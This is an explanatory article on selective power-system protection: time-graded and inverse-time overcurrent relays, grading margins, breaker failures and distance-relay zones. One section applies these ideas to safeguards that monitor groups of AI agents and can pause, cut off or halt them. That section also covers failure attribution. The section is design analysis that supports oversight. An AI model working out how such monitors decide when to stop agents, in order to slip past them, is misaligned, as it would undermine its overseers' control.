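# Time-graded and unit protection: two ways to stop only the faulty part, and which suits AI safeguards

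## What is selectivity, and why does protection need it?

Power system protection detects faults in an electrical network and disconnects the equipment they affect. A fault is an abnormal condition that requires disconnection, usually a short circuit, in which current bypasses the load through a path of very low resistance. Protection is selective when it disconnects the faulty part and leaves the rest of the network running. This is difficult because short-circuit current also flows through healthy equipment on its way to the fault.

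### A short circuit in the third cable

In a simple network, a source feeds three sections of cable in a row, with customers on each section. Each section has a circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt a short-circuit current, at the end nearer the source. A relay beside each breaker monitors the current and signals the breaker to open. The sections and their relays are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from the source outwards. Engineers use "upstream" for nearer to the source and "downstream" for further from it, so relay 1 is upstream of relay 2.

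Now a digger cuts into section 3 and short-circuits it. Current flows from the source through sections 1 and 2 and into the fault. There is only one path, so all three relays measure the same current, many times the normal load. Opening breaker 3 would clear the fault and keep the customers on sections 1 and 2 supplied. Opening breaker 1 would also clear it, but would black out everybody. The reading at relay 1 shows that there is a fault downstream, but not which section it is in.

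Could the size of the current give the place away? A more distant fault has more cable in front of it, so more impedance (the opposition a circuit offers to alternating current) and less current. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, a chapter of the manufacturer's protection handbook, works this through for an 11,000-volt supply. The source has an impedance of 0.485 ohm and the first cable 0.24 ohm. Dividing the voltage of one phase, about 6,350 volts, by the total gives roughly 8,800 amperes for a fault at the end of that cable. But the strength of the source varies, and at its weakest its impedance is 0.93 ohm. Extending the same arithmetic to three equal cables gives these currents, rounded, in amperes:

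| Place of the fault | Strong source | Weak source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of section 1 | 13,100 | 6,800 |
| End of section 1 | 8,800 | 5,400 |
| End of section 2 | 6,600 | 4,500 |
| End of section 3 | 5,300 | 3,800 |

A reading of 5,400 amperes at relay 1 could come from a fault at the end of section 1 when the source is weak, or from one most of the way along section 3 when the source is strong. Even with a constant source, two faults a few metres apart, one on each side of a breaker, differ in current by about 0.1%, which Schneider Electric considers too little to distinguish in practice. Current can be used to locate a fault where a large impedance separates two breakers, because it creates a step in fault current that a plain run of cable does not. In the handbook's example, a fault beyond a transformer draws 2,200 amperes, and one just before it draws at least 5,250, even from the weak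 source.

### Relays, zones and backup

A current transformer on the conductor supplies the relay with a scaled-down copy of the main current. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* describes how this copy energises the relay, which then trips the breaker, meaning that it opens the breaker automatically. The relay does this by closing a contact so that a battery drives the coil that releases the breaker's mechanism. According to Schneider Electric's *Fundamentals of Protection Practice*, this coil needs up to 50 watts for a small distribution breaker and 3,000 watts for a large one at extra-high voltage.

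A zone is the part of the system that one protective device or scheme is responsible for. In the example, each section of cable is the zone of the relay at its head. According to GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, a classic introduction to the field, a failure inside a zone should trip all the breakers in that zone and no others. Engineers let neighbouring zones overlap slightly around a breaker. A fault in the overlap trips more breakers than necessary, but a gap would be worse because no relay would clear a fault there.

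Every link in this chain can fail: the supply of current or voltage to the relay, the battery, the relay itself, the trip circuit and the breaker. Backup protection acts if the device nearest the fault fails to clear it. If breaker 3 jams, for example, breaker 2 has to open, and section 2 loses its supply along with section 3. Backup therefore disconnects more of the network, and, as GE Vernova stresses, it must give the primary protection time to act first.

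Because relays 1 and 2 also serve as backup, an engineer cannot solve the problem of the three cables by making them insensitive to faults in section 3. A fault there would then keep burning if the section's own breaker jammed. The upstream relays have to respond to a fault in section 3 but must not trip first.

### Five properties, and why they conflict

Electropedia's *selectivity of protection* (1995), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines selectivity as the ability "to identify the faulty section" or phase. Under Schneider Electric's definition, a scheme is selective if it trips only the breakers needed to isolate the fault. The second definition is more useful because it concerns the outcome and does not require any device to identify the faulty section. Three relays can together disconnect the right section even though none of them has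 located the fault. Engineers also call selectivity discrimination or coordination.

Speed is the ability to operate soon after a fault begins. The energy a fault releases is proportional to the square of the current times the duration, so at the same current, a fault that lasts one second releases ten times as much energy as one that lasts a tenth of a second. According to Schneider Electric, an arc can burn through copper conductors within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. On a heavily loaded network, a fault that persists can also push generators out of step with one another and bring down the whole system.

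Sensitivity is the ability to detect even the smallest faults in the zone. Dependability is the ability to trip whenever there is a fault in the zone, and security is the ability not to trip when there is none. Security in this sense has nothing to do with attackers. Electropedia's *security of protection* (1995) defines it as the probability of having no unwanted operation under given conditions over a given time.

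*Transmission Line Setting Calculations* (Thompson and Heidfeld, 2014) describes two "knobs" an engineer can adjust, sensitivity and delay. Both involve trade-offs in the three-cable example. Suppose relay 1 trips at once on any current above 8,800 amperes. With a strong source, it covers section 1 and, in theory, nothing beyond. With a weak source, even a fault right beside the relay draws only 6,800 amperes, so the relay does not trip, which makes it very secure but not at all dependable.

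So the engineer lowers the setting to 5,000 amperes. Relay 1 now responds to every solid short circuit in section 1, whatever the state of the source. But when the source is strong, it also responds to every one in sections 2 and 3, and blacks out all three sections each time. The lower setting has made the relay more dependable but less secure. Adding a delay so that a downstream breaker can open first restores the security, but makes the relay slower to clear faults in section 1, where speed matters most because the fault currents are largest.

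Altuve, Zimmerman and Tziouvaras (2015) point out in *Maximizing Line Protection Reliability, Speed, and Sensitivity* that the conflict remains when a second relay is added. Suppose each of two independent relays misses one fault in a hundred. If either can trip the breaker alone, a fault goes uncleared only when both miss it, which happens once in ten thousand faults. But either relay can also trip the breaker by mistake, so false trips roughly double. Requiring both relays to agree reduces false trips but leaves about two faults in a hundred uncleared. Engineers have long accepted that trade-off for busbars, the heavy conductors at which many circuits meet, because tripping one by mistake can cut off a wide area. Requiring two relays out of three to agree gives some protection against both errors but needs a third relay.

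On transmission lines, engineers have traditionally made the opposite choice. Thompson and Heidfeld explain that power networks usually tolerate the loss of one more healthy line better than an uncleared fault. They cite a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, in which about 94% of misoperations were false trips. Part of that imbalance arises because, across a network, faults are more common in a relay's neighbouring sections than in its own. A fault in section 3, for example, tests the dependability of one relay and the security of two.

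Recent figures look similar. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), which covers the western North American grid, reports 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Only six of the 53 were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, but WECC treats these as more severe because the fault stays on the system longer and remote protection has to clear it.

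False trips also do harm. According to a passage quoted in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, misoperations have historically made most cascading blackouts worse. In *Dependability Versus Security*, Pond, Lu and Mack (2009) describe a cycle in which a utility makes its relays more sensitive after a missed fault, runs for some years without incident, then has an unnecessary trip and undoes the change. They argue that modern relays and communications can improve dependability and security together. This is plausible, because the two conflict most when a relay has only its own reading to go on.

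### Two routes to selectivity

Engineers achieve selectivity in two general ways. In time grading, they give each device a longer delay than the one downstream of it, so that the devices trip in a fixed order starting with the one nearest the fault. The difference between successive delays is called the grading margin. In unit protection, devices take measurements at every boundary of a zone and trip at once if the result shows that the fault is inside. They typically add up the currents entering the zone, and the sum is called the differential current.

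The choice depends largely on how long a network can tolerate a fault. Schneider Electric reports that distribution circuits, which bring power to local customers and do not normally need faults cleared quickly, usually have time-graded protection. Generating plant and extra-high-voltage lines need faults cleared as fast as possible, so they normally use unit protection.

### The question for AI agents

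Some AI systems consist of several agents, programs in which a large language model works towards a goal in steps, uses tools and passes its results to other agents. In a chain of three, the first agent might collect figures, the second do calculations with them, and the third write a report and send it to a client. If the first agent invents a figure and the second calculates correctly from it, the error becomes visible only in the third agent's report.

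*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the "final failure symptom", which is the visible mismatch at the end of such a chain (here, the wrong report), from the earliest decisive error, which is the agent and step that caused the failure. Finding that agent and step is called failure attribution. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents a benchmark for failure attribution, defines the task in much the same way.

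A fault is easier to locate on the cable than among agents. The last relay to measure the large current is the one at the head of the faulty section, whereas the last agent to show the symptom may be the furthest from the cause. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes how local errors spread through tightly coupled agents until the cascade obscures where it began. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that human annotators working from records of such failures often disagree about the source. These works mostly concern ordinary task failures, such as a wrong final answer, and attribute them after the run has ended, but a safeguard has to act while the agents are still working.

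Here, a safeguard is a mechanism that monitors agents and can stop them. Its zone is the set of agents it is responsible for, together with their tools and accounts. A safeguard can trip in several ways. It may pause one agent, which leaves the others running with whatever that agent has already sent them. It may revoke an agent's access, so that the agent can still produce text but can no longer reach files, payments or other systems. Or it may halt a whole group, including healthy agents, much as opening breaker 1 cuts off all three sections. The terms dependability and security carry over directly. A dependable safeguard stops a failing agent in its zone, and a secure one leaves the agents alone when none is failing.

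An alarm may be enough where trouble develops slowly. GE Vernova allows for this in power stations, where an alert operator can sometimes correct an abnormal condition without taking important equipment out of service, but warns against relying on an operator where the response must be quick and accurate. The hard case for AI is when a safeguard has detected a problem in a group of agents, there is little time before the harm spreads, and nothing reliably indicates which agent is responsible. Time grading would need a delay the system can tolerate, and unit protection would need a measurement that shows which side of a boundary the failure is on. It would take evidence to establish whether groups of AI agents allow either method, and how much would be lost by halting the whole group if they allow neither.

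## How does delay make the nearest device act first?

On a line with a source at one end, opening any breaker between the source and the fault stops the fault current for every relay. Time grading relies on this. The relay nearest the fault trips its breaker first, so the slower relays upstream stop timing before they trip.

### Fixed delays

Schneider Electric gives an example with four relays in a row. Relays 1 to 4, counting outwards from the source, have delays of 1.8, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 seconds, so the grading margin between neighbouring relays is 0.4 seconds.

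If a short circuit occurs beyond relay 4, fault current flows past all four relays and starts all four timers. After 0.6 seconds relay 4 trips its breaker, which might need another 0.1 seconds to interrupt the current. The current then stops 0.3 seconds before relay 3 would trip, so relay 3 resets, as do relays 1 and 2. If the fault is between relays 2 and 3, no fault current reaches relays 3 and 4, and their timers never start. Relay 2 trips after 1.4 seconds, and relay 1 resets.

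Each relay's timer starts when the current exceeds a set level, called the current setting. How far the current exceeds that level doesn't affect which breaker opens. The relays need no communication link, because the upstream timers stop when the fault current stops.

If breaker 4 jams, the current continues and relay 3 trips after 1.0 second. If breaker 3 also jams, relay 2 trips after 1.4 seconds. ABB calls this "inherent backup protection" because the relays that provide it already protect other sections. The backup depends on the current at which each relay is set to respond. According to GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Overcurrent Relays*, a chapter of an older textbook, a relay should respond even to the smallest short-circuit current at the far end of the next section. That current should be at least 1.5 times the setting, because friction can slow or stop a mechanical relay when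 the current barely exceeds its setting.

The setting must also exceed any normal load. Schneider Electric suggests a margin of at least 5%, because a modern relay typically resets only when the current falls to 95% of its setting. With a lower setting, a relay could keep timing after a downstream breaker had cleared the fault, and then trip on ordinary load.

The main drawback of fixed delays is that the faults nearest the source, which draw the most current, last longest. In the example, a short circuit just beyond relay 1 draws 6,000 amperes for 1.8 seconds, and one just beyond relay 4 draws 1,200 amperes for 0.6 seconds. The first current is five times as large and flows for three times as long, so in the same resistance it releases 75 times as much energy. According to ABB, a short circuit also lowers the voltage for customers on healthy circuits until a breaker clears it, and load then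 peaks as the voltage recovers. Together, the dip and the peak make the disturbance more likely to spread.

### How long the margin has to be

If the margin is too short, two relays trip for one fault, so some customers lose their supply needlessly and engineers find it harder to locate the fault. A margin that is too long makes every relay further upstream slower than it needs to be.

GE Vernova expresses the minimum as a sum. For relay 1 to stay closed while relay 2 clears a fault,

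T₁ = T₂ + B₂ + O₁ + F

where T₁ and T₂ are the operating times of the two relays, B₂ is the time breaker 2 takes to interrupt the current, O₁ is the overtravel of relay 1, and F is a safety allowance. Overtravel, or overshoot, is the tendency of a relay to keep going after the current has stopped. Many older relays contain a metal disc that turns while fault current flows and closes a contact at the end of its travel. The disc has momentum, so it can still reach the contact shortly after the fault has gone.

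Modern relays have no disc, but they also reach a point after which they cannot cancel a trip. ABB calls this last part of the delay the retardation time and allows 30 milliseconds for it. If the fault disappears during that time, the relay still trips.

Schneider Electric's formula for the margin, t′, separates out the measurement errors:

t′ = ((2E_R + E_CT) / 100) × t + t_CB + t_o + t_s

- t is the operating time of the relay nearer the fault, in seconds.
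- E_R is that relay's basic timing error, as a percentage. The formula doubles it to allow for the worst case.
- E_CT is an allowance, also a percentage, for error in the current transformers that supply the relays.
- t_CB is the time the breaker takes to interrupt the current.
- t_o is the overshoot.
- t_s is a final safety margin.

Schneider Electric applies this to a downstream relay that operates in 0.5 seconds. With an electromechanical relay and a conventional breaker, the margin is 0.375 seconds. With a static relay, an electronic type without moving parts, and a fast vacuum breaker, it can be as low as 0.24 seconds. The parts are as follows, in seconds, with the breaker times worked out from the totals:

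| Part of the margin | Older equipment | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Relay and current-transformer errors | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Breaker | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Overshoot | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Safety margin | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.375 | 0.24 |

Most of the reduction comes from the breaker, the overshoot and the safety margin. The error term barely changes because the current transformers account for 10 percentage points of it in both cases.

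Fixed delays need no allowance for errors in the measured current, since those errors do not change the delay. ABB calculates a margin of 150 milliseconds for modern relays with fixed delays: 50 for timing errors in the two relays, 50 for the breaker, 30 for the retardation time and 20 for safety. In ABB's example where the delay depends on the current, the margin is 360 milliseconds. The downstream relay should take one second but could be 8% late, and the upstream relay could be 14% early. To be sure of waiting 1.08 seconds, the upstream relay needs a nominal delay of 1.08 / 0.86, or about 1.26 seconds. So about 260 of the 360 milliseconds cover uncertainty about when the two relays will operate.

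Testing can reduce that uncertainty. Durand's (2015) seminar slides, *Overcurrent Protection & Coordination for Industrial Applications*, give a margin of 0.4 seconds for disc relays set by hand. The margin drops to 0.3 seconds when the same type of relay has also been tested on site, because the allowance for errors falls from 0.22 to 0.12 seconds.

Sources disagree about which margin to use when the two relays are of different types. Schneider Electric recommends the margin that suits the downstream relay. Durand bases it on the upstream relay, allowing 0.3 seconds if that relay has a disc and 0.2 seconds if it does not. Durand's rule better fits how overshoot works, because the upstream relay is the one that has to stop in time.

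### Using the current to shorten the wait

On a plain run of cable, as the 11,000-volt example showed, an engineer can't avoid delay by giving each relay a current setting that only faults in its own section exceed. The fault current also depends on the strength of the source.

The method works where a transformer separates two relays. Schneider Electric starts with the 2,200 amperes that a fault beyond the transformer draws, then adds 20% for relay errors and 10% for variation in the network. Set at the resulting 2,860 amperes, the relay can trip at once for every fault on the cable before the transformer without tripping for faults beyond it.

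Most cases lie in between, with a current that gives some indication of where the fault is but does not settle it. Engineers then use inverse-time relays, which trip sooner the larger the current. For the curve known as standard inverse, the operating time in seconds is

t = TMS × 0.14 / (I_r^0.02 − 1)

Here I_r is the measured current divided by the relay's current setting I_s, so a relay set to 300 amperes that measures 6,000 has an I_r of 20. TMS is the time multiplier setting, which the engineer chooses to stretch or shrink the whole curve. With a TMS of 1, the relay takes about 10 seconds at twice its current setting, 3.0 seconds at ten times and 2.3 seconds at twenty times. As I_r approaches 1, the time grows without limit.

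Replacing the fixed delays in the four-relay chain with standard inverse curves gives these operating times for a fault just beyond each relay:

| Relay | Current setting (A) | Fault current (A) | Fixed delay (s) | TMS | Inverse time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest source) | 300 | 6,000 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 175 | 3,500 | 1.4 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
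| 4 | 57.5 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Schneider Electric's figure appears to list the multipliers in the opposite order, with 0.2 for the relay set to 300 amperes. That order cannot be right, because for a fault just beyond relay 2, relay 1 would trip after 0.56 seconds, before relay 2 trips at 0.68 seconds.

Relay 1 now clears the largest faults in about half the time, and the chain is still selective. For a fault just beyond relay 2, both relays measure 3,500 amperes. That is 20 times relay 2's setting but less than 12 times relay 1's, so relay 2 trips after 0.84 seconds, while relay 1 would take 1.17. This 0.33-second gap is slightly less than the 0.4 seconds Schneider Electric states for the example, but more than modern equipment needs at that operating time.

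A fault just beyond relay 1 raises the current to 6,000 amperes. No other relay in the chain carries that current, so relay 1 doesn't need to give another relay time to trip first. A fixed-delay relay still waits 1.8 seconds. An inverse relay waits less because the larger current suggests that the fault is nearby.

Inverse curves are slower than fixed delays on small faults. Below about 1,500 amperes, relay 1 takes longer on its inverse curve than the fixed 1.8 seconds, and at 600 amperes it takes 4.2 seconds. Inverse curves also help less where the fault current depends mainly on how much generation is running. GE Vernova recommends them particularly for distribution circuits, where the current depends mostly on the fault's location. Fixed delays are easier to coordinate where the strength of the source varies widely.

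Engineers can choose steeper curves where current falls quickly with distance. The very inverse curve is t = TMS × 13.5 / (I_r − 1), and the extremely inverse curve is t = TMS × 80 / (I_r² − 1). When the current drops from seven to four times the setting, the operating time rises by about 40% on the standard curve, doubles on the very inverse curve and more than triples on the extremely inverse curve. The extremely inverse curve suits circuits with fuses, whose melting time also falls with the square of the current. It also tolerates the brief surge when refrigerators, pumps and water heaters all switch back on after an outage.

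Engineers can also add an instantaneous element, which trips without deliberate delay above a high current setting. Schneider Electric describes a chain in which the last relay trips at once above 500 amperes. The largest fault beyond that relay draws 1,100 amperes, and without the instantaneous element the engineer would need a 0.4-second margin at that current. With it, the margin only has to hold up to 500 amperes, where the curves are further apart. The engineer can therefore lower the next relay's TMS from 0.2 to 0.15, which cuts its tripping time by a quarter at every current on its curve.

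The high setting has to limit the relay's reach, which is how far along the line it responds to faults. A fault current can briefly exceed its steady value when the fault begins, so an instantaneous element may respond to a fault beyond its section, which engineers call transient overreach. To allow for this overreach, Schneider Electric considers it satisfactory to use a setting of 130% of the largest current for a fault beyond the section.

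### How delay accumulates

In GE Vernova's procedure, engineers set the relay furthest from the source first and work back towards the source, because each delay depends on the one downstream. With fixed delays and equal margins, a relay with n others downstream waits for the shortest delay plus n margins. If the shortest delay is 0.6 seconds and the margin is 0.4 seconds, the relay at the source waits 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.8 seconds in a chain of four, and would wait 4.2 seconds in a chain of ten. With ABB's margin of 0.15 seconds, it would still wait 1.95 seconds in a chain of ten, slightly longer than in the chain of four with the 0.4-second margin.

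Delay can build up faster with inverse relays, because part of the margin is a percentage of the downstream relay's time. This is clearest on short cables, where the fault current hardly changes along the cable, so relays nearer the source don't act much faster. With the older equipment in Schneider Electric's calculation, each relay must take 1.25 times as long as the one downstream of it, plus 0.25 seconds. If the relay furthest downstream takes 0.5 seconds, the next three take 0.88, 1.34 and 1.93 seconds. With the best equipment, those three take 0.74, 1.03 and 1.37 seconds.

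In a more realistic example, Schneider Electric sets the relays for an industrial site with an 11,000-volt supply. The relay on an outgoing circuit operates in 0.05 seconds. With a margin of 0.3 seconds, the next relay upstream takes 0.35 seconds. The third relay is timed for a fault just beyond the second. The current there is larger, so the second relay operates faster and the third needs a delay of only 0.51 seconds.

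The electricity company owns the relay nearest the source and requires it to have a standard inverse curve, so the engineer uses the same curve for the relay just below it. The relays further down have extremely inverse curves. Curves of different shapes can converge or cross, and a setting for this second relay that gives the right margin at one current does not give it at others. The engineer therefore raises the second relay's TMS from 0.15 to 0.275. At the maximum fault current of 22,700 amperes, this lengthens its operating time from about 0.51 to 0.93 seconds, so the company's relay has to wait 1.23 seconds.

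The engineer in this example found settings that worked, but Schneider Electric warns that a site may have to accept poor coordination over part of the current range if another party owns a relay and refuses to change its settings. It also considers satisfactory grading for every fault rare in all but very simple networks.

The margin between two inverse curves varies with the current. Durand shows a pair of relays with a margin of 0.2 seconds at 10,000 amperes and only 0.06 seconds at 20,000. If a utility strengthens its supply and doubles the fault current, the margin may disappear even if the relay settings stay the same. This helps explain why GE Vernova describes overcurrent protection as the simplest and cheapest kind but the quickest to need readjustment. Durand's remedy is to add a fixed minimum delay at high currents.

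GE Vernova advises setting the margin at the largest fault current because curves of the same type move apart as the current falls. In the four-relay chain, for example, relay 2 takes 2.1 seconds and relay 1 takes 4.2 seconds at 600 amperes. But timing errors also grow with operating time. Schneider Electric notes that a relay may be up to 7.5% late and still meet its specification. On a six-second delay, that is 0.45 seconds, more than the common fixed margin of 0.4 seconds. Schneider Electric therefore recommends checking the margin over the whole range of currents.

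Loops are harder still, because fault current can reach a relay from either side. In a ring with one source, an engineer can use directional relays, which respond only to current flowing one way. The engineer treats the ring as if it were cut at the source and grades the relays clockwise, then anticlockwise. Schneider Electric's example has six relays facing each way, with delays from 0.1 to 2.1 seconds. If generators feed the ring at several points, there is no obvious furthest relay to start from. Where loops share circuits, GE Vernova recommends trial and error, and adds that some of these networks cannot be selective unless operators keep certain breakers open in normal use. Engineers therefore often choose other methods, such as distance relays, which combine delay with an estimate of how far away the fault is.

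### When the downstream breaker is late

A grading margin works only if the downstream relay and breaker finish within a known time. If they take longer, the upstream device trips as well, even though the right breaker was already opening. The engineer can set the margin to allow for ordinary errors but not for a breaker in bad condition.

*Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), mentions 19 reported cases in 2015 and 2016 in which a breaker failed to trip. In 12 of them the breaker did open, but slowly. The guide doesn't give the number of successful operations, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these cases. Still, late opening seems to deserve as much attention as outright failure.

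Large substations often have breaker-failure protection, which applies the same idea over a short distance. When a relay signals a breaker to open, a timer starts, and if the breaker has not cleared the fault in time, the scheme trips the neighbouring breakers. NERC's *Breaker Failure Due to Trip Coil Polarity* (2018) describes a temporary fault on a 115,000-volt line during which one breaker was slow to operate. The scheme opened the other two breakers at the switching station, which left the station without power.

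NERC's *Preparing Circuit Breakers for Operation in Cold Weather* describes a larger loss. Ice apparently caused two successive faults on a 500,000-volt line at about −16 °C. A hydraulic malfunction kept one breaker from responding to the second fault, and the cold made two others very slow to trip on one phase. An entire substation and a 1,150-megawatt nuclear plant went offline. The manufacturer added heaters to keep moisture from freezing in the slow breakers' air valves.

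In both cases the backup scheme worked as designed. A longer timer might have kept the healthy equipment in service if the slow breakers had eventually cleared the fault, but it would also have prolonged every fault in which a breaker had jammed. Time grading can be fast only if the downstream device's longest possible operating time is short and known, and the same would apply to a supervisor that waits for an AI agent's own safeguard to act first.

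The IEEE PSRC, an engineering committee on power system relaying, notes that a backup relay at another substation receives no indication of when the local relay ordered its breaker to open. Remote backup therefore needs a longer delay than local breaker-failure protection, and it is less selective.

Upstream protection can still be the last defence when all the protection at one site fails. On 13 July 2019 a fault occurred on a 13,000-volt cable on the West Side of Manhattan. Chandler (2019), *Con Edison Release Preliminary Findings from West Side Power Outage*, reports that neither the primary nor the backup relays at the local substation isolated the fault. A transmission substation further upstream did, and about 72,000 customers lost power, some for more than five hours. The utility, Con Edison (2019), later traced the failure to a flawed connection between some of the sensors and the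 relays at the local substation.

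## How do distance relays combine reach with delay?

A distance relay measures the voltage at its end of a line and the current flowing into the line. During a solid short circuit, the voltage divided by the current is roughly the impedance of the conductors between the relay and the fault. That impedance is proportional to length, so it gives an estimate of how far away the fault is. If the fault is clearly on the relay's own line, the relay can trip without delay.

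### Dividing voltage by current

GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Distance Relays* uses the example of a 50-mile, 138,000-volt line with about 0.8 ohm of reactance per mile, or 40 ohms in total. Reactance is the part of impedance that comes from the magnetic field around the conductors, and on a high-voltage line it is much larger than the resistance.

The voltage of one phase of this line is about 79,700 volts. Suppose the source behind the relay has a reactance of 10 ohms when strong and 40 ohms when weak. With the strong source, a short circuit at the far end of the line draws 79,700 / (10 + 40), or about 1,590 amperes. With the weak source, a short circuit only a quarter of the way along draws the same current, 79,700 / (40 + 10), so an overcurrent relay could not distinguish the two faults.

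The voltages do differ. The voltage at the relay equals the current times the impedance between the relay and the fault, so it is about 63,700 volts in the first case and 15,900 in the second. Dividing each by 1,590 amperes gives 40 ohms and 10 ohms, which are the right distances. If E is the source voltage, Z_S the source impedance and Z_F the impedance of the line as far as the fault, then

I = E / (Z_S + Z_F) and V = I × Z_F, so V / I = Z_F

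and the strength of the source drops out.

In GE Vernova's example, transformers scale the current down by a factor of 120 and the voltage by 1,200, so the relay measures the whole line's impedance as 4 ohms instead of 40. The figures below are for the line itself.

In normal service the ratio is much larger, because the voltage is high and the current is low. A load of 300 amperes on this line gives about 266 ohms. The engineer sets the relay's reach by choosing the impedance below which it responds.

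### Why the far end of the line is hard to place

*Grouped Protection Elements*, part of a relay manual, lists the sources of error in the estimate as the current and voltage transformers, the relay, transient overreach and uncertainty about the line's impedance. The relay itself contributes less than 5%.

Suppose the errors add up to 10% in either direction. For a fault 95% of the way along the line, the true impedance is 38 ohms and the relay could measure from 34 to 42. For a fault 2.5 miles into a similar line beyond it, the true impedance is 42 ohms and the relay could measure from 38 to 46. A reading of 40 ohms could therefore come from either fault, but the relay is responsible for clearing only the first.

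*Considerations and Benefits of Using Five Zones for Distance Protection* (Abboud, Bell and Smyth, 2018) describes further sources of error. When two lines share the same towers, current in one induces a voltage in the other, which can make a fault to earth look nearer or further than it is. A large fault current can also saturate the iron core of a current transformer, which then no longer reproduces the current in full, so the relay receives too small a current and calculates too large an impedance. In one example, the relay responded to a fault at the far end of the line within one cycle of the alternating current, stopped responding for two cycles while the transformer was saturated, and then responded again.

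Engineers deal with this by letting the relay trip instantly only for faults within part of the line, usually the first 80% to 90%. With the limit at 80%, or 32 ohms, the relay would trip by mistake for a fault just beyond the far end only if its reading were at least 20% too low. Errors also make it uncertain whether the relay will trip instantly for a fault near the 80% point, but this affects only the speed of the trip, since the fault is on the relay's own line either way.

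### Three zones

For the rest of the line, the relay has to wait. A traditional distance relay has three steps of reach, each with its own delay, and engineers call them zones 1, 2 and 3. These zones extend beyond the equipment the relay is mainly responsible for, and those of neighbouring relays overlap heavily. Typical settings for the 40-ohm line, with a second 40-ohm line beyond it, would be:

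| Zone | Reach | Impedance (ohms) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the line | 32 | None |
| 2 | The whole line and 20% more | 48 | 0.33 |
| 3 | The whole line, the next line and a little more | 88 | 1.0 |

Abboud and colleagues give 20 cycles as a typical zone 2 delay, which is a third of a second on a 60-hertz network. They also cite a minimum zone 2 reach of 1.18 times the line's impedance, so that errors do not leave the end of the line uncovered. Zone 3 usually waits one to two seconds. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2010 rule, *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard*, zone 3 typically covers the protected line plus more than the full length of the longest line leaving the substation at its far end.

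Now take both lines, running from west to east, with generators at each outer end. Relay A is at the west end of line 1 and relay B at its east end. Relay C is at the west end of line 2 and relay D at its east end. Each relay responds only to faults in the direction of its own line. With the settings above and no measurement error, three faults have these results:

| Fault | Relay A | Relay B | Relay C | Relay D |
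|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% along line 1 | 20 ohms: trips at once | 20 ohms: trips at once | No response | 60 ohms: starts timing, resets |
| 95% along line 1 | 38 ohms: trips after 0.33 s | 2 ohms: trips at once | No response | 42 ohms: starts timing, resets |
| 5% into line 2 | 42 ohms: starts timing, resets | No response | 2 ohms: trips at once | 38 ohms: trips after 0.33 s |

Relay A gets almost the same reading for the second and third faults, 38 ohms and 42 ohms, and both readings start the same timer. Whether relay A trips depends on relay C. If the fault is on line 2, relay C trips at once and its breaker stops the current through relay A long before the 0.33 seconds are up. If the fault is on line 1, relay C does not trip, the current from the west continues, and relay A trips. The delay has to include a grading margin long enough for relay C's breaker to open.

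The same arrangement provides backup. If breaker C jams during the third fault, relay A trips after 0.33 seconds. If breaker C jams during a fault halfway along line 2, relay A reads 60 ohms and trips in zone 3 after one second.

With distance relays, delays need not build up along a chain of lines as they do with overcurrent relays. Relay A's zone 2 reaches 48 ohms, and relay C's zone 1 covers line 2 as far as 72 ohms from relay A. Relay C therefore trips instantly for any fault on line 2 that is within relay A's zone 2, and relay A's delay only has to outlast that trip. With ten such lines in a row, every relay could use the same zone 2 delay of 0.33 seconds. In a chain of ten overcurrent relays whose fixed delays start at 0.6 seconds and rise by 0.4 seconds at each relay, the one nearest the source would wait 4.2 seconds.

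This fails when the next line is short. If line 2 had an impedance of only 5 ohms, relay C's zone 1 would end 44 ohms from relay A, and relay A's zone 2 would reach 48 ohms. A fault in the last 1 ohm of line 2 would start the zone 2 timers of both relays, and both would trip after 0.33 seconds. The engineer would have to give relay A a longer zone 2 delay.

Because a relay estimates a fault's location only roughly, it can trip instantly only for faults that must be on its own line even allowing for error. With 80% reach from each end, both relays trip instantly for faults in the middle 60% of the line. For faults in the remaining 40%, one end keeps feeding the fault for a third of a second. The section with instant tripping is shorter where the estimate is worse, as on lines with series capacitors that cancel part of their reactance. Abboud and colleagues report that zone 1 may cover as little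 as 20% of such a line, or that engineers may have to switch it off.

### When load looks like a distant fault

For relay A to back up all of line 2, its zone 3 has to reach further than the line lengths suggest. Suppose another generator at the middle substation feeds as much current into line 2 as arrives from relay A. For a fault at the far end of line 2, the current in line 2 is then twice the current at relay A, so the voltage drop along line 2 also doubles. Relay A reads 40 + 2 × 40 = 120 ohms instead of 80, and an 88-ohm zone 3 would miss the fault.

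But a longer reach brings the relay closer to tripping on load. A faulted line is mostly reactance, while ordinary load behaves mostly like resistance. Many distance relays trip when the measured impedance falls inside a circle on a plot of resistance against reactance. The circle extends mainly in the direction of reactance, but it also covers some resistance. In comments to FERC, WECC said the reach in the direction of load is at least half the reactive reach. For an 88-ohm zone 3, that is at least 44 ohms. At normal voltage, a load of about 1,800 amperes would bring the impedance measured on the example line down to 44 ohms. At 85% of normal voltage, about 1,500 amperes would be enough. Doubling the reach would halve both currents.

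This happened in northern Ohio on 14 August 2003. From 15:05, three 345,000-volt lines belonging to the utility FirstEnergy touched trees and tripped on real short circuits. Their load shifted to other lines, and over the next hour a series of 138,000-volt lines overloaded and tripped too. One of these, the Dale-West Canton line, tripped at 16:05:55 and pushed more power onto the Sammis-Star line, a 345,000-volt line into the area (NERC, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, 2004).

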